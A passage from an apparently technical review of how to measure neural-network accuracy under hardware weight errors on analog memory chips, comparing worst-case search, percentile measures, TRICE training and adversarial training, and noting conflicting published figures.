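2. The allowed set contains every perturbation that the hardware may produce.
3. A network is therefore fit for such uses only if its accuracy is acceptable under the worst perturbation in the set.

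The conclusion follows, so the dispute is about whether the premises hold for real chips.

One objection to reporting the worst case is that it is too unlikely to design for. Yan and colleagues put its probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and say that engineers can safely ignore it in ordinary conditions. They cite their 2022 paper for this figure, but neither paper derives it.

An engineer needs the total probability of all the combinations of weight changes that push accuracy below an acceptable level. The probability of one combination doesn't show how harmful it is. If each of LeNet's 105,000 weights moves up or down by exactly ε, every combination has a probability below 10⁻³¹⁰⁰⁰, including the harmless ones. The acceptable level may also be far above the worst-case accuracy. The worst of 100,000 random draws reduced ConvNet's accuracy from 85% to 60%, which would already be disastrous in a medical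 device.

For independent errors, though, the objection is strong. Even the nuclear industry, one of the examples where failure is intolerable, uses a 59-run rule that limits only the 95th percentile of the output. Roy and colleagues applied this rule to mean-pressure errors in their heat-exchanger task. For five models, the largest error among 59 random devices was between 4.51% and 4.92%, so all five passed a 5% threshold. Search then found devices with errors of 6.42% to 6.87%, and 0.1% to 0.8% of 1,000 random devices also exceeded the threshold. The rule worked as intended, because it covers only 95% of devices.

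### Correlated errors

The tiny probabilities depend on errors being independent. Yan and colleagues assume this in their simulations, although they note that fabrication defects are correlated locally and across a whole chip.

A perturbation that is practically impossible when weight errors are independent can be common when they are shared. In a memory array, the weights that feed one class can sit in a single column. If a class score adds up 100 inputs of 1 each, and each weight's error is uniform between −0.03 and 0.03, independent errors typically shift the score by about 0.17. The chance of a shift of 1.5 or more is below 1 in 10¹⁷. If a fault in shared circuitry gave every device in the column the same error, the score would shift by at least 1.5 half the time. A positive shared error would raise that class's score on every image, pushing the network towards predicting that class.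 Real arrays presumably lie between these extremes, and simulations with independent errors can't show where.

In the optical study, Roy and colleagues tied the settings of the four layers together. On the porous-material and swirling-fluid tasks, this changed the error found by search by at most 2% but raised the largest error among random devices by 14–48%. Correlation barely changed the worst case on these tasks, but it made bad devices more likely to be drawn by chance. On the cavity task, the ties excluded the most damaging devices, and the error found by search fell by 14–45%.

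The allowed set therefore probably doesn't describe the hardware well. It includes combinations of errors that physical processes may never produce, and it leaves out drift beyond ε, which occurs in real devices. Its main advantage is that write-verify enforces a tolerance during programming, whereas engineers rarely know the joint distribution of errors.

### Testing each chip

Roy and colleagues also question whether probability applies to a finished device, because the device is one fixed point in the allowed set and its position is "unknown rather than random". A supplier that guarantees the performance of every device within tolerance has to cover the worst one. This reasoning seems right for a guarantee but less relevant to a manufacturer deciding whether a process is good enough, because frequencies matter when there are many chips.

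Testing every chip after programming, as Yan and colleagues advise for safety-critical uses, removes much of the uncertainty about each chip's accuracy. Testing on 10,000 images measures an accuracy near 95% with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. A chip that scores 95% is not the worst case in the allowed set, even if that worst case would score 0%. Bad chips then mainly cost money, because the manufacturer can discard them.

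The result holds only while the chip does not change. Conductances drift, and noise on real analog hardware also varies with conditions such as temperature, according to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025). *Variance-Aware Noisy Training* (2025) points out that ordinary training with noise assumes the noise is constant over time and between devices. It instead draws the noise level at random for each training image.

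After a chip passes its test, the relevant allowed set contains the weight changes that could occur before the next test. This set is centred on the measured weights rather than the intended ones. Yan and colleagues did not search this set, so their results don't show how far a tested chip could deteriorate.

### Deliberate tampering

A worst-case measure is most clearly justified when an attacker injects faults into memory. The attacker chooses the perturbation, so its probability under random manufacturing errors does not matter.

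However, a limit of 0.03 on every weight is a poor model of such an attacker. Flipping a high bit changes one weight by a lot, and each flip takes effort, so the natural limit is on the number of weights changed. Sun and colleagues reduced ResNet-34 to chance accuracy by changing only 100 weights, each by up to 1. A network could withstand small changes to all its weights and still fail when a few weights change by a lot.

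### What the 1st percentile leaves out

The alternative is k-th percentile performance (KPP), for which Yan and colleagues recommend a small k, such as 1, as a realistic worst case. With k = 1, 99% of chips perform at least as well as the reported figure, which excludes extreme combinations. They estimate it from 10,000 draws, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.9 points. Qin and colleagues still preferred this measure in 2026 because they considered the true worst case hard to use as an engineering target.

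A k of 1 is lenient for safety-critical uses. If a manufacturer made a million chips and tested none of them, about 10,000 would score below the 1st percentile. Lowering k quickly increases the computing time. It takes about 300,000 draws to be 95% confident that the lowest accuracy among them is below the 0.001st percentile. At the speed reported in 2022, that would take 11 days for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

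KPP also doesn't measure how bad the worst chips are. Two networks could have the same 1st percentile accuracy of 80%, and so the same KPP, even if the worst 1% of chips average 78% accuracy with one network and 10% with the other. Also reporting the average accuracy of the worst 1% of draws would reveal the difference without requiring any more draws.

### TRICE

To improve KPP, Yan and colleagues modified variation-aware training, also called noise-injection training. At each step, this method adds random errors to the weights, computes the gradient, and removes the errors before updating the weights. The errors normally come from a Gaussian. The modified method, TRICE (training with right-censored Gaussian noise), replaces any error above a threshold with the threshold itself. If the threshold is two standard deviations, an error of 2.7 standard deviations becomes 2, while an error of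 −2.7 is unchanged.

On CIFAR-10, TRICE raised 1st-percentile accuracy by up to 25.09 points for VGG-8 and 26.01 points for ResNet-18, compared with training with ordinary Gaussian noise. With two models of ferroelectric memory devices, whose errors depend on the stored value, the gains were up to 15.61 and 12.34 points. The gains depended on the noise level, and TRICE did about as well as the other methods when the noise was too weak to matter or too strong for any of them to work.

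The proposed explanation is less convincing than the gains. For an error Δ in a single weight, the loss is approximately

$$\ell(w+\Delta) \approx \ell(w) + g\,\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}h\,\Delta^2,$$

where g is the gradient and h is the curvature. Yan and colleagues conclude that a network has a better KPP when ℓ(w) and h are small and g is far from zero. Gaussian noise averages zero, so it doesn't push g away from zero during training. Censored noise has a negative average, which does.

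The conclusion about g appears to be wrong because it relies on a straight-line approximation to the Gaussian's cumulative distribution, which is accurate near the centre but not in the tail, where a low percentile lies. If h = 2 and Δ follows a standard Gaussian, the increase in loss that only 1% of errors exceed is 6.63 when g = 0 and 7.83 when g = 1, so the larger gradient makes the bad cases worse. The straight-line approximation instead gives 1.54 when g = 0 and 1.29 when g = 1, a decrease.

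The censoring also changes the average error very little. With a threshold of two standard deviations, which seems to be the published setting, the average error is −0.0085 standard deviations. Cutting off the upper tail beat every alternative by at least 8.76 points on LeNet, but cutting off the lower tail should have worked equally well if only the size of g mattered.

Part of the gain may come from tuning. TRICE searches for the best noise level during training, up to twice the level expected on the chip, while the conventional method trains at the expected level. Running the same search with plain Gaussian noise would show how much the censoring contributes.

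### Whether the measure changes the ranking

Variation-aware training can do very well on average accuracy but may do poorly in the worst case. *On the Reliability of Computing-in-Memory Accelerators for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that this training cut the average accuracy loss from device errors on CIFAR-10 from 76.44% to 0.45%. In *Negative Feedback Training*, Qin, Yan and colleagues (2023) also judge their method by average accuracy, over 200 random draws. But a ResNet-18 trained with noise on Tiny ImageNet scored only 3.57% under worst-case search. The networks and error levels differ, so this contrast is only suggestive.

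Yan and colleagues published worst-case results in 2022 and again in December 2023 that should allow a direct comparison, but the two versions disagree. The accuracies below are percentages found using LWC at a bound of 0.03, with standard deviations over three trained networks.

| Network and dataset | Variation-aware training, 2022 paper | Variation-aware training, 2023 paper | Adversarial training, both papers |
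|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 18.58 ± 0.80 | 81.58 ± 0.80 | 98.26 ± 1.05 |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 63.71 ± 3.76 | 3.71 ± 3.76 | 67.09 ± 3.85 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 32.84 ± 17.20 | 2.84 ± 1.20 | 34.84 ± 13.20 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 3.57 ± 3.48 | 3.57 ± 3.48 | 7.41 ± 8.10 |

The differences look like typing errors, since the LeNet figures have their first two digits swapped and the others have gained or lost a digit. The text does not show which version is right. Yan and colleagues still describe adversarial training as only slightly better than variation-aware training, which fits the 2022 figure for ConvNet. But they also report that variation-aware training improved ConvNet's worst-case accuracy by at most 10 points, which fits the 2023 figure. Until someone reruns the experiment, the conflicting cells should not be used to support any conclusion, including the claim that adversarial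 training is far better than random noise on LeNet.

The adversarial training results agree in both papers, although LWC was used to generate the training perturbations and also to compute the final scores. Adversarial training worked well on LeNet, but the results for ResNet-18 varied widely between runs and stayed close to failure on Tiny ImageNet.

A-TRICE combines the two approaches. At each training step, it computes one loss under a single signed-gradient step on the weights and another under right-censored noise, then trains on a weighted sum of the two. Yan and colleagues report that it improved worst-case accuracy by up to 33 points over variation-aware training on ConvNet. They also compared it with TRICE on that network:

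| Device variation | Accuracy without noise in training (%) | Accuracy with TRICE (%) | Accuracy with A-TRICE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.93 | 84.52 | 84.17 |
| 0.1 | 12.20 | 34.16 | 56.05 |
| 0.2 | 3.34 | 8.86 | 16.05 |
| 0.3 | 1.51 | 4.30 | 10.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 2.85 | 10.74 |

TRICE was designed to improve a percentile, but it also raised worst-case accuracy, so it is better than training without noise on both measures. A-TRICE did better still at a variation of 0.1, but its accuracy was close to chance at 0.3 and above.

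The scale of device variation in these results seems to be ten times the perturbation bound, since the 1.51% at 0.3 is exactly what F-LWC found for ConvNet at a bound of 0.03. LWC found 4.27% at that bound. If the scales do correspond this way, F-LWC probably produced these scores, although the article attributes its final results to LWC. A-TRICE trains against a one-step version of F-LWC, so an independent search would be a better test.

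The A-TRICE results are also hard to reconcile with those for adversarial training. At a bound of 0.03, adversarial training left ConvNet with 67.09% accuracy, while A-TRICE apparently reached only 10.13%. Yan and colleagues left adversarial training out of the A-TRICE comparison because they consider it a special case of A-TRICE. Adversarial training used the full LWC search at each step, which may explain some of the difference in accuracy, but one of the figures could also be wrong.

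Tsai and colleagues had less success with adversarial training. Their MNIST network, trained against weight PGD at ε = 0.01, had close to chance accuracy at every ε they tested, and they concluded that the method was "not effective".

The adversarially trained network may never have learned the task. It scored only 10% even at the smallest ε, and the paper does not report its accuracy without an attack. At ε = 0.01, the attack leaves even an ordinary network at about 10%, and gradients from a network that damaged may be of little use for training. Starting with a smaller ε and raising it gradually might have worked, so this result isn't strong evidence against adversarial weight training in general.

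The optical study compares the measures more cleanly because Roy and colleagues scored the same models in several ways. Models trained without varying the 32 settings had the lowest error on the nominal device in three of the four tasks and the highest error under search in all four. Testing 200 random devices was enough to reveal this weakness. Fine-tuning on a mixture of random and searched devices did best on average, both by the maximum error over random devices and by the error under search. These two measures disagreed mainly about methods in the middle of the ranking. Random testing is unusually informative with only 32 settings, so the measures could disagree more when individual weights are varied.

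### Choosing a measure

For random manufacturing error, a percentile is usually the better measure. The engineer should choose k based on the number of chips and the harm a bad one could do, and should report the assumed distribution, any correlations in it, and a confidence limit. If the manufacturer tests every chip, the same random draws can be used to estimate how many it must discard, and a separate test should cover later drift. Worst-case search is still useful as a warning. If it finds a damaging pattern that a shared fault could produce, such as an error common to a whole column, the engineer should add that fault to the random model.

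For deliberate tampering, the appropriate measure is the lowest accuracy found across several strong searches. The searches should be allowed the same weight changes as the attacker, including the same number of bits and the same layers. A percentile of accuracy under random errors would be misleading, because changes chosen using gradients can severely reduce accuracy at sizes where random changes have almost no effect.

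A ranking of defences should report both the low percentile and the worst case at several values of ε, averaged over several trained networks. It should also include at least one search that none of the defences trained against. If different defences do best on the two measures, the choice depends on whether the main threat is random changes to the weights or an attacker.
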